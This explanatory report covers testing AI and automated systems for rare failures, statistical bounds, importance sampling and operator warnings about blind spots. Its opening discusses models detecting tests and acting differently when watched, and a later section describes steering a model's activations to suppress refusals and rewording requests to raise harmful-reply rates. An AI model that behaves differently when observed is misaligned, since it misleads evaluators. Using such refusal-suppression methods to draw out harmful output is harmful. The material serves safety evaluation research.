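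The evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is weaker than the evidence that models can detect tests. Williams and colleagues had language models read GPT-5.2's reasoning and actions and rate how far its thoughts about being tested had affected its decisions. The raters found an effect more often in tests of misconduct than in replayed conversations. But a rater can mistake a passing remark for a cause, and can't detect an influence that the model didn't write down. Stronger evidence would come from giving a model the same task with and without clues that it is a test, and comparing how often it misbehaved.

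The error could also go in either direction. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its developer would gain false confidence. But a model might also take an invented scene for fiction and play along, misbehaving where it otherwise wouldn't, which would be a false alarm. Sheahan and Carroll's comparison of 11 models offers some indirect reassurance, because the models ranked in almost the same order in invented scenes as in ordinary chats. That would be unlikely if awareness of being tested affected some models much more than others. But the ranking would also stay the same if every model behaved worse in use than in tests by the same amount.

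### The cost of realism

How much realism a test needs depends on the decision it has to support. A simulator with many flaws can still help engineers find possible failures, because they can check each failure it produces. To choose between two versions of a system, a developer needs a simulator whose flaws affect both versions about equally. Estimating how often a system will fail in use requires the most realism, since any flaw that makes failures more or less common also distorts the estimate. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which decision a simulation is meant to inform before they judge whether it is realistic enough.

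Making tests more realistic quickly adds time and labour. At GoMentum, about eight people needed half a day to set up a single scenario and another half day to drive about 25 runs. Replaying all 26 or so simulated failures four times each would have taken at least two more full days. Simulated tools take less effort to run but need maintenance. Nubank can generate 100 simulated chats in under ten minutes, but most of its engineering effort went into connecting the simulator to the agent and keeping the two compatible. The bank warns that if simulated records don't match the format of real ones, reconciling them can cancel out the time saved.

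Realistic tests of AI agents can also be dangerous because they are more likely to include working connections to the outside world. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had reached real systems outside the test. Copies of code and read-only connections reduce this risk, but read-only connections also prevent testers from seeing what a model's changes would do to a live system.

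## What tests can show about rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic test contains a limited number of cases, and a rare failure may not occur in any of them. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10 million, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including such a case. If the chatbot handles a billion conversations a day, the failure happens about 100 times a day.

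A sample of real use gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate but will usually miss failures this rare. A search may find the dangerous advice within hours, but it doesn't show how often that advice occurs in real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and still miss others, for instance by varying the wrong part of the input.

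### The rule of three

A test without failures still limits how high the failure rate can be. Suppose each case fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n cases pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean result would be, and statisticians usually draw the line where its chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

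p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if 1,000 cases pass without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

To show that the dangerous advice occurs in fewer than one conversation in 10 million, a tester would need 30 million conversations without an instance of it. Williams and colleagues, who replayed 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, leave such rare failures to tests designed to provoke them.

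The rule also shows that a test with no failures can reveal little about a blind spot. If a blind spot makes up 0.1% of use, a random sample of 3,000 cases has a 5% chance of missing it entirely, and a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten cases from it. If all 10,000 pass, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.03%, but the failure rate inside the blind spot could still be as high as 26% (with so few cases, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n). To get that limit down to 1%, the tester needs about 300 cases from the blind spot, which means 300,000 random cases unless the tester already knows about the blind spot and can collect the 300 directly.

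All these figures are reliable only if the cases are independent. If 30,000 conversations come from 300 people who each ask much the same thing 100 times, the tester learns little more than they would from 300 conversations. The system and its use must also stay the same after the test, and someone must notice every failure.

### How far a car has to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

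Stronger claims need much more driving. The third column of this table gives Kalra and Paddock's estimates of how long it would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The last column gives the time at 4 million miles a week, roughly the pace Waymo has reported for its fleet.

| Claim about deaths | Miles needed | 100 cars | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after no deaths at all | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.3 years |
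| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years | 53 years |

At the mileage in the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the test would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove a car safe by test driving before they release it.

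Waymo's cars have since driven much further than any fleet of that time, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to the company. Over that distance, human drivers at the national rate would have caused about three deaths. Supporting the weakest claim in the table would take 275 million miles without a death, so even a perfect record would fall just short. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category, so its mileage can't be treated as free of deaths. The company considers the distance too short for a statistical comparison of fatalities.

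The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo's figures imply about 183 crashes with any reported injury, compared with 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They also imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 for human drivers. With three events instead of none, the 3 in the rule becomes about 7.8, so the true rate of these more serious crashes is probably below 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with 21 for human drivers.

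The results for single cities show how quickly the evidence thins out when someone divides it. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where it counted none. The rule of three treats these three records very differently:

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Human rate per million miles | Upper limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
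| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the cars are almost certainly safer than human drivers by this measure. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same clean record, so Atlanta's figures alone can't rule out that Waymo's cars are worse. Waymo publishes margins of error with these percentages, but a reader who sees only "100%" would think the three results are equally strong.

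The total mileage also combines many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because dividing the data would weaken the statistics, and it relies on separate tests before each release. But a new version may contain a fault that earlier ones didn't have, as happened with the school buses. At 4 million miles a week, a new version would need more than a year to cover 275 million miles on its own. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance, so the record provides little evidence about other roads.

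A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock's approach ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take extensive precautions when building such a car, so the better question is how much driving adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose earlier tests lead engineers to believe there is an 80% chance that their car causes deaths at a tenth of the human rate and a 20% chance that it causes them at twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance of the higher rate falls to about 3%.

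That takes little more than a third of the 275 million miles. But the conclusion depends on the engineers' initial 80%, and engineers who have overlooked a blind spot are likely to set that figure too high.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, introduced in the section on simulation, can save testers most of this effort if they know which conditions are dangerous and how common those conditions are. They test the dangerous conditions more often than they occur in actual use, then correct for this by giving each failure there a smaller weight.

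Let p(x) be the probability of case x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate in use is the sum of p(x)F(x) over all cases. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves that sum unchanged:

failure rate = Σ p(x)F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn with the test's probabilities. A tester who draws n cases that way can therefore estimate the failure rate as

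(1/n) × the sum of [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × F(xᵢ).

The ratio p/q is the weight of each case. Suppose fog makes up 0.1% of use but half of a set of 1,000 tests. The system fails 200 tests, all of them in fog. Each of these failures has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate in use is

200 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

A direct check gives the same answer. The system failed 200 of 500 foggy tests, which is 40%, and 40% of 0.1% is 0.04%. Someone who forgot the weights would report a failure rate of 20%, which is 500 times too high.

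A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about one foggy case, and there would be a 67% chance of seeing no failures. A tester would need more than 800,000 random cases to measure the contribution of fog as precisely as the weighted test does.

### When the weights mislead

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed frequency of fog. If fog makes up 0.3% of use on the coast where the system will run, the true failure rate there is 0.12%, three times the estimate. More tests won't correct this error, because it comes from the assumed frequency of fog.

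A worse problem arises if the tests never reach some failure region. Suppose the system also fails whenever the sun is low, which happens in 0.1% of use, but the testers ran all their clear-weather tests at midday. The true failure rate is then 0.14%, but the estimate remains 0.04%, and its margin of error doesn't account for the missed failures. These tests violate a condition stated in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), that q(x) must be above zero wherever p(x) is.

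Barely meeting that condition doesn't help much. If one test in 10,000 has a low sun, a set of 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of including none. In the other 10% of cases, each failure in low sun has a weight of 10 and adds a percentage point to the estimate. The method would give the right answer on average over many repetitions, but a developer runs the test once and will probably get a figure that is much too low.

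The ordinary cases matter too. In the fog example, each clear-weather test has a weight of almost 2, so a single failure would have raised the estimate from 0.04% to 0.24%. The testers saw no failures in 500 clear-weather tests, but by the rule of three the failure rate in clear weather could still be as high as 0.6%. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) likewise warn in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* that testers must include some obviously safe cases to keep the estimate unbiased.

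Weng and colleagues report that others have used importance sampling successfully to evaluate self-driving cars. The best-known example is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), published in Nature. The team used records of ordinary driving to train simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, adding the simulated vehicles to what it perceived. They reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The speed-up depends on a good model of how often human drivers make such manoeuvres, which has the same role as the frequency of fog.

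### Extrapolating from near-failures

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, try to forecast failures that have not yet occurred in a test. A pass-or-fail result discards information, because a language model that refuses a harmful request once may still have a small chance of complying each time someone asks. The researchers measure this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each request and study how the highest value grows as the number of requests increases.

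Their method works roughly as follows.

1. The testers take a few hundred requests and calculate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. They fit a straight line and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

The straight line follows, under fairly general conditions, from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It means that the size of the probability's exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the riskiest request in 10 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 100 has one of 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If that continues, it will be 4.5 for the riskiest request in 1,000, 3.4 in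 10,000 and 2.5 in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests is therefore forecast to have about a 0.3% chance of producing a harmful reply, although the first 100 requests probably produced none.

To test this, the team had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than that. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

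Most of these forecasts predict how likely the model is to write one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, because researchers can calculate that probability without generating any replies. In a smaller experiment with actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The forecasts assume that people will make the same kinds of request in use as in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. They also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while a popular service may receive millions of times as many requests as a typical test contains.

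Extending the line can miss blind spots because it assumes that the worst request in 100,000 is a more extreme version of the worst in 100. If one request in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that disables the model's refusals, the ten riskiest requests in a sample of 1,000 will probably show no sign of it. The method can forecast how much worse a known weakness will get among rarer requests, but it can't predict a separate weakness that doesn't appear in the sample.

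### Making a model misbehave to measure how rarely it does

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to measure elicitation probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues have now used it to do so. They first showed how misleading a single reply can be by giving 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

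Generating 10,000 replies per request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers made an unsafe copy of each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction that makes refusals less likely. They blended the copy with the original so that every reply the original could give remained possible. They then drew replies from the blend and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the blend. For example, a harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the blend as from the original counts as a thousandth of a failure.

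The weights here are exact because a language model assigns an exact probability to every reply, whereas testers in the fog example had to guess how common fog is. On the requests they could check, Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the replies. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, when plain sampling would have had only a 5% chance of producing even one harmful reply.

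Much smaller estimates are harder to trust. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the method put Llama's chance of a harmful reply at about one in 8 million. Comparison with plain sampling can't confirm that estimate, because by the rule of three, 10,000 harmless replies would show only that the chance is below 3 in 10,000. The estimates also depend on an automated judge to classify replies as harmful or harmless. If the true rate of harmful replies were one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, false alarms would outnumber harmful replies about ten to one.

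Small changes of wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. The team had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. One rewording of the xenophobia request raised Llama's chance of a harmful reply from one in 8 million to 28%. Even a precise measurement for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when someone words the same request differently.

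To estimate the risk across many requests, Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so rewordings of the same request appeared in both parts, which made forecasting easier than it would be for new requests. The method also needs access to a model's internal workings, which outside auditors of commercial models seldom have. The team has not yet tried it on long conversations or on models that reason before they answer.

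### Existence, an upper limit or a rate

Developers and buyers can judge a test by which of these claims it supports:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One failure from a search, confirmed in reality | The failure exists | A correct definition of failure |
| No failures in n random cases from use | The rate is below about 3/n | Independent cases, unchanged use, and testers who notice every failure |
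| Many failures in a random sample | A rate, with a margin of error | The same conditions |
| Failures in weighted tests | A rate for the kinds of case tested | Correct frequencies, and tests that reach every failure region |
| A trend in near-failures | A forecast of the rate | Rare cases that continue the trend |
| A search that found no failure | None of these | |

The last row matters because developers may be tempted to present a search that found no failures as proof of safety. The rule of three doesn't apply to such a search, because the testers didn't draw their cases at random from actual use and may have looked only where the system doesn't fail.

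Testers can also combine claims. In the fog example, the weighted tests show that fog alone causes failures in about 0.04% of use, so the total can't be much lower than that. If the team also ran 5,000 random clear-weather cases without a failure, everything outside fog could add at most 0.06%, and the total would be between roughly 0.04% and 0.10%. To narrow that range much further, the team would need more tests in clear weather, where it least expects failures.

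## Whether knowing the blind spots helps operators

People disagree about how much it helps to tell operators about a system's blind spots. Optimists expect that an operator who knows a system fails in fog will overrule it in fog and rely on it elsewhere. Sceptics expect operators to ignore the warning, forget it, or start distrusting the system in clear weather too.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) supports the view that knowing an AI's blind spots helps operators. Researchers planted failures in an AI that fought on the player's behalf in a combat video game. In one version, the AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left corner of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood how their AI failed were better at choosing when to use it. They could also prevent the failure by using their own units to lure enemies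 out of that corner. But players who work out such a rule may also be better at the game, which could explain part of their success.

### Which failures people can learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn a system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Players inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The researchers assigned the correct verdicts at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves, only when to trust Marvin.

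For one player, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to distrust small red circles but kept accepting wrong verdicts on small blue ones. She then learned to distrust the blue ones, made a mistake on a red one, and finally realised that colour didn't matter. Other players can make the opposite mistake and distrust all small objects, which is the overreaction that sceptics predict.

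Players scored higher when one rule described all of Marvin's failures, such as "red and square", than when there were two, such as "red and square" or "small and circular". They also did better when the objects had fewer visible features. Players still improved with practice when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on others. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share of players who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

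Real systems usually make some errors outside their blind spots, so the boundaries of those blind spots may be harder to learn than most of those in the game. The results also overstate how well the players did, because the team discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players. There is still little research on the question, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI error.

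### Updates that move the errors

An operator who has learned where a system fails may have to relearn this after an update. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions with the more accurate software, because she still trusts it on those patients.

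The team tested this with the Marvin game. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players' scores improved. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Their knowledge of the old errors now worked against them, and they scored lower than players who got no update. A player who accepted every verdict would have earned about a cent a round at 85% accuracy, compared with nothing at 80%.

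To measure how far an update can upset what people have learned, Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

The team calculated the compatibility score for programs that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, training each program first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Scores ranged from 40% to 76%. A program for predicting hospital deaths scored lowest, although its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. Few real updates use 25 times as much data as the previous version, so typical scores may be higher. Developers can also penalise new errors during training. In the team's experiments, this improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy up to a point, beyond which accuracy fell.

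### Telling people where the system fails

Learning an AI's weaknesses from experience means making mistakes, which is acceptable in a game but not in a hospital. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) instead told people where an AI was weak. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite pictures or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a description of its accuracy whenever a case belonged to one of two weak groups. The researchers made up the AI's answers to control its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one weak group, and one of five in the other.

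On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone. They did not on satellite pictures, where people alone were already right about 90% of the time. Judging the descriptions themselves requires a comparison with people who saw only the AI's answers. The difference in overall accuracy between those two groups was not statistically significant in any of the three tasks.

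The descriptions helped most with two kinds of woodpecker that people could tell apart without help. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on these birds than people working alone, and adding the descriptions removed this harm. In the review task, the descriptions made no significant difference within the weak groups. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know how to use the information, since on their own they could identify fake reviews only 56% of the time. But because a review is either real or fake, anyone who learned that the AI was right on 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks could have been right on 80% of them by reversing its answers.

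Most of the improvement on reviews came from the ordinary cases, where people who saw the descriptions relied more on the AI. This added reliance is useful if the testers have found all the serious weaknesses. But if they missed one, such as poor performance at night, a warning that only mentions fog could lead an operator to trust the AI too much then.

### Teaching rules

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained people before they started work. Their program looks for groups of cases in which people rely on an AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should rely on it, so it leaves out weaknesses that people already handle well. A language model then writes a rule describing each group by comparing cases inside it with similar ones outside. During training, a person tries a case from the group and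 learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see the rule with more examples, and later repeat the lessons they got wrong.

In one task, people decided whether a blurred street picture contained a traffic light, and in the other they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some people also saw case-by-case advice on whether to use the AI's answer.

| Who decided | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, questions |
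|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and advice on cases, no training | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and advice on cases, after training | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Training people on the traffic-light task was the only help that made a statistically significant improvement over giving them the AI alone. Training had no effect on the questions, perhaps because GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people already knew when to be careful. Advice without training appeared to reduce accuracy on the questions, but the drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

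Everyone in the study, trained or not, first read a card that listed the AI's accuracy on different kinds of picture. According to the card, the AI was right on 62% of pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% of those with none. These figures are correct but nearly useless to an operator, who can't know which one applies without first finding the traffic lights.

In an earlier study by the same team, people saw examples and then had to describe an AI's weak areas themselves. Only half described them correctly, and that half performed significantly better than the rest. This is a good reason to give operators a tested description instead of a collection of failures.

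### When a warning pays

A warning improves decisions if the operator gains more by overruling the system inside the blind spot than they lose by overruling it elsewhere. The vision system from the first section is right on 98.5% of ordinary cases and 50% of foggy ones, and 3% of cases are foggy. Suppose an operator working alone is right 80% of the time in any weather. After being warned about fog, the operator decides alone when a case looks foggy and otherwise accepts the system's answer. The operator recognises 80% of the foggy cases.

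In 10,000 cases, 300 are foggy and the operator recognises 240 of them. The system would have been right on 120 of those 240 and the operator is right on 192, a gain of 72 correct answers. But when the operator mistakes an ordinary case for a foggy one, the chance of a correct answer on that case falls from 98.5% to 80%.

| Ordinary cases mistaken for foggy | Correct answers gained in fog | Correct answers lost elsewhere | Net change |
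|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 0 | +72 |
| 1% (97 cases) | 72 | 18 | +54 |
| 4% (388 cases) | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 10% (970 cases) | 72 | 179 | −107 |

False recognition therefore cancels the gain at about 4%. In general, let w be the share of cases in the blind spot, a the system's accuracy outside it, b its accuracy inside, and h the operator's own accuracy. If the operator recognises a share r of the cases in the blind spot and wrongly sees the condition in a share f of the others, the change in overall accuracy is

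w r (h − b) − (1 − w) f (a − h),

and the gain disappears when

f = w r (h − b) / [(1 − w)(a − h)].

The limit on false recognition depends heavily on how accurate the operator is inside the blind spot. Fog makes it hard for people to see too. If the operator is right on only 55% of foggy cases, the gain shrinks from 72 to 12, and mistaking 0.7% of ordinary cases for foggy ones cancels it. If the operator does no better than the system in fog, the warning has no benefit.

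When a blind spot is rare, the operator can mistake only a few ordinary cases for foggy ones before the warning does more harm than good. With fog in 0.3% of cases and the original accuracies, the limit falls to 0.4% of ordinary cases. The limit is higher when errors in fog are more serious than errors elsewhere, and reaches 20% if they do five times as much harm.

The experiments make warnings look more helpful than they would be in most real settings. In Cabrera and colleagues' study, a third of the cases belonged to weak groups, which would raise the 4% limit to 65%. The descriptions appeared on exactly the right cases, so participants didn't have to recognise the condition themselves. The task took about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would remember a warning months later.

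### Automation bias

An operator who knows about a blind spot may still accept a wrong answer in it because of automation bias, the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed this bias in aviation, medicine and the military to how people divide their attention. People are most likely to skip the check when they already have a lot to think about.

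*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the effect in pathologists' estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments made with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, about 7% of the 560 assessments. That figure understates how often experts give in to bad advice, because some of the advice was good. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

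General training about AI does not reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

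The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. It also didn't test warnings about particular blind spots, because the course taught doctors to be careful with AI in general. A doctor who knows only that a model sometimes makes mistakes has no reason to overrule it in one case rather than another.

Explanations don't solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted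 itself.

Sources can also mislead. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions, first alone and then with an AI assistant that cited medical literature. The doctors also judged whether each citation supported the assistant's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was right and the assistant wrong, the doctor's response depended on the citations:

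| Doctor's view of the citations | Doctor kept the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None supported the assistant's wrong answer | 23 of 25 times (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 times (35%) |

The doctors were following a sensible rule, since the assistant was right on 93% of questions where most doctors thought a citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But the rule fails when a citation appears to support a wrong answer. The numbers in the table are also small. Nobody assigned the citations at random, so harder questions might explain part of the difference.

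The doctors also seem to have overruled the assistant too often, based on the study's counts. The assistant was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so they would have scored about five points higher by accepting every answer. Encouraging them to be more sceptical in general could have made this worse, so they needed to know which answers to doubt.

### Military staff under time pressure

For military staff, the sources offer experience and policy advice rather than experiments. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes an exercise in which AI produced a plan of action in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes. Some of the AI's plans were unusable, such as one that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. An officer who knows about this weakness can check the forecast, but each check uses up some of the time the AI saved. Major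 General Luke Cropsey favours restricting AI at first to narrow uses where staff have a good sense of what the answer should look like.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that officers may not be able to check recommendations independently when time is short. They also expect officers who repeatedly defer to the system to lose skill, which would lower h in the formula and make even a well-recognised warning less useful. They recommend teaching operators and commanders how these systems fail. The traffic-light results offer some support for such training if it covers specific failures, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that a general course would not be enough.

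### Conditions the operator cannot perceive

Sometimes a failure depends on something the operator can't see. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch. For example, a program might use trends in a patient's test results that the doctor hasn't seen, so its failures look random to the doctor even if they follow a strict rule.

Telling the doctor about the rule doesn't help, because the doctor would overrule the system as often on ordinary cases as on cases in the blind spot. With the original figures for fog, an operator who overruled 100 randomly chosen cases would gain about one correct answer among the three foggy cases and lose about 18 among the other 97. Accepting every answer would be better, though it would leave the blind spot as dangerous as before.

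The warning must then come from the system, for instance from a run-time detector. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a warning with 72 AI-trained doctors. They received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each piece of advice, a traffic-light colour and the average score given by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

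This is the best evidence here that a warning can counteract automation bias, but the trial's design favoured the warning. Half of the cases contained errors, so false alarms had fewer chances to do harm than in ordinary use. The researchers also planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all three models share ChatGPT's blind spot, the light will be green even though ChatGPT is wrong.

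If neither the operator nor the system can detect the condition, the only option left is to limit use based on something people can observe. For example, Epic advises against using its sepsis score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. A nurse can't see whether the score is unreliable, but can see when the patient arrived and whether the laboratory has returned a count. This limit leaves some patients without a usable warning from the software.

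## What a blind-spot report should tell operators

An operator can act on a warning only if it describes something they can observe and tells them what to do about it. The people who buy and supervise a system need more, because they must judge how far to believe a finding and whether it applies to their site. A complete finding has eight parts:

- The condition, in words the operator would use. "Sun visible in the camera picture" works. "Image saturation above 0.8" doesn't, because nobody on duty can see it.
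- What the system does there, and whether it gives any sign of trouble. An operator who expects a warning light will wait for one.
- The failure rate, with its interval and the population it refers to. Seven failures in 20 cases and 350 in 1,000 both give 35%, but after only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 18% to 57%.
- How testers found and confirmed it. A rate from a search that tried to cause failures says little about ordinary use, and a description that nobody has checked on fresh cases may be wrong.
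- The likely consequence. A buyer needs this to decide how much inconvenience a precaution is worth.
- What to do. A warning without an instruction leaves each operator to invent one.
- The system version, because an update can remove a weakness or move it elsewhere.
- What nobody tested. Otherwise, readers may assume that the system is sound everywhere the report doesn't mention.

### A specimen finding

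Skerry, an invented system, uses cameras to detect small boats coming in through a harbour entrance and sounds an alarm so that staff can warn departing ferries.

| Item | Finding 7 |
|---|---|
| Condition | The sun is visible in the east camera's picture and an open boat under 6 metres is coming in. On clear mornings this means roughly the first hour after sunrise. |
| What Skerry does | It often misses the boat and sounds no alarm. In 39 of 42 misses the screen read "clear". In the other 3 it read "view degraded". |
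| Failure rate | Skerry missed 42 of 120 boats in this condition, or 35% (95% interval 27% to 44%). At other times it missed 12 of 600 chosen at random, or 2% (1.1% to 3.5%). |
| Population | Open boats under 6 metres entering this harbour from 2 March to 26 April 2026. There were 3,000 arrivals, 120 of them (4%) in this condition. Some boats came in many times, so the true intervals are probably wider. |
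| How testers found it | A patrol officer reported a missed dinghy on 12 February. Testers staged 14 sunrise runs, and Skerry missed 9. They then wrote down the condition and compared Skerry's alarms with radar records for eight weeks. The failure rate leaves out the staged runs. |
| Likely consequence | A boat may cross the ferry channel before anyone warns the ferry. None of the 42 misses led to a collision. |
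| What to do | While the sun is in the picture, ignore "clear" and watch the radar. Keep acting on Skerry's alarms. |
| Version | 4.2.1. Do not assume that this finding holds after an update. |
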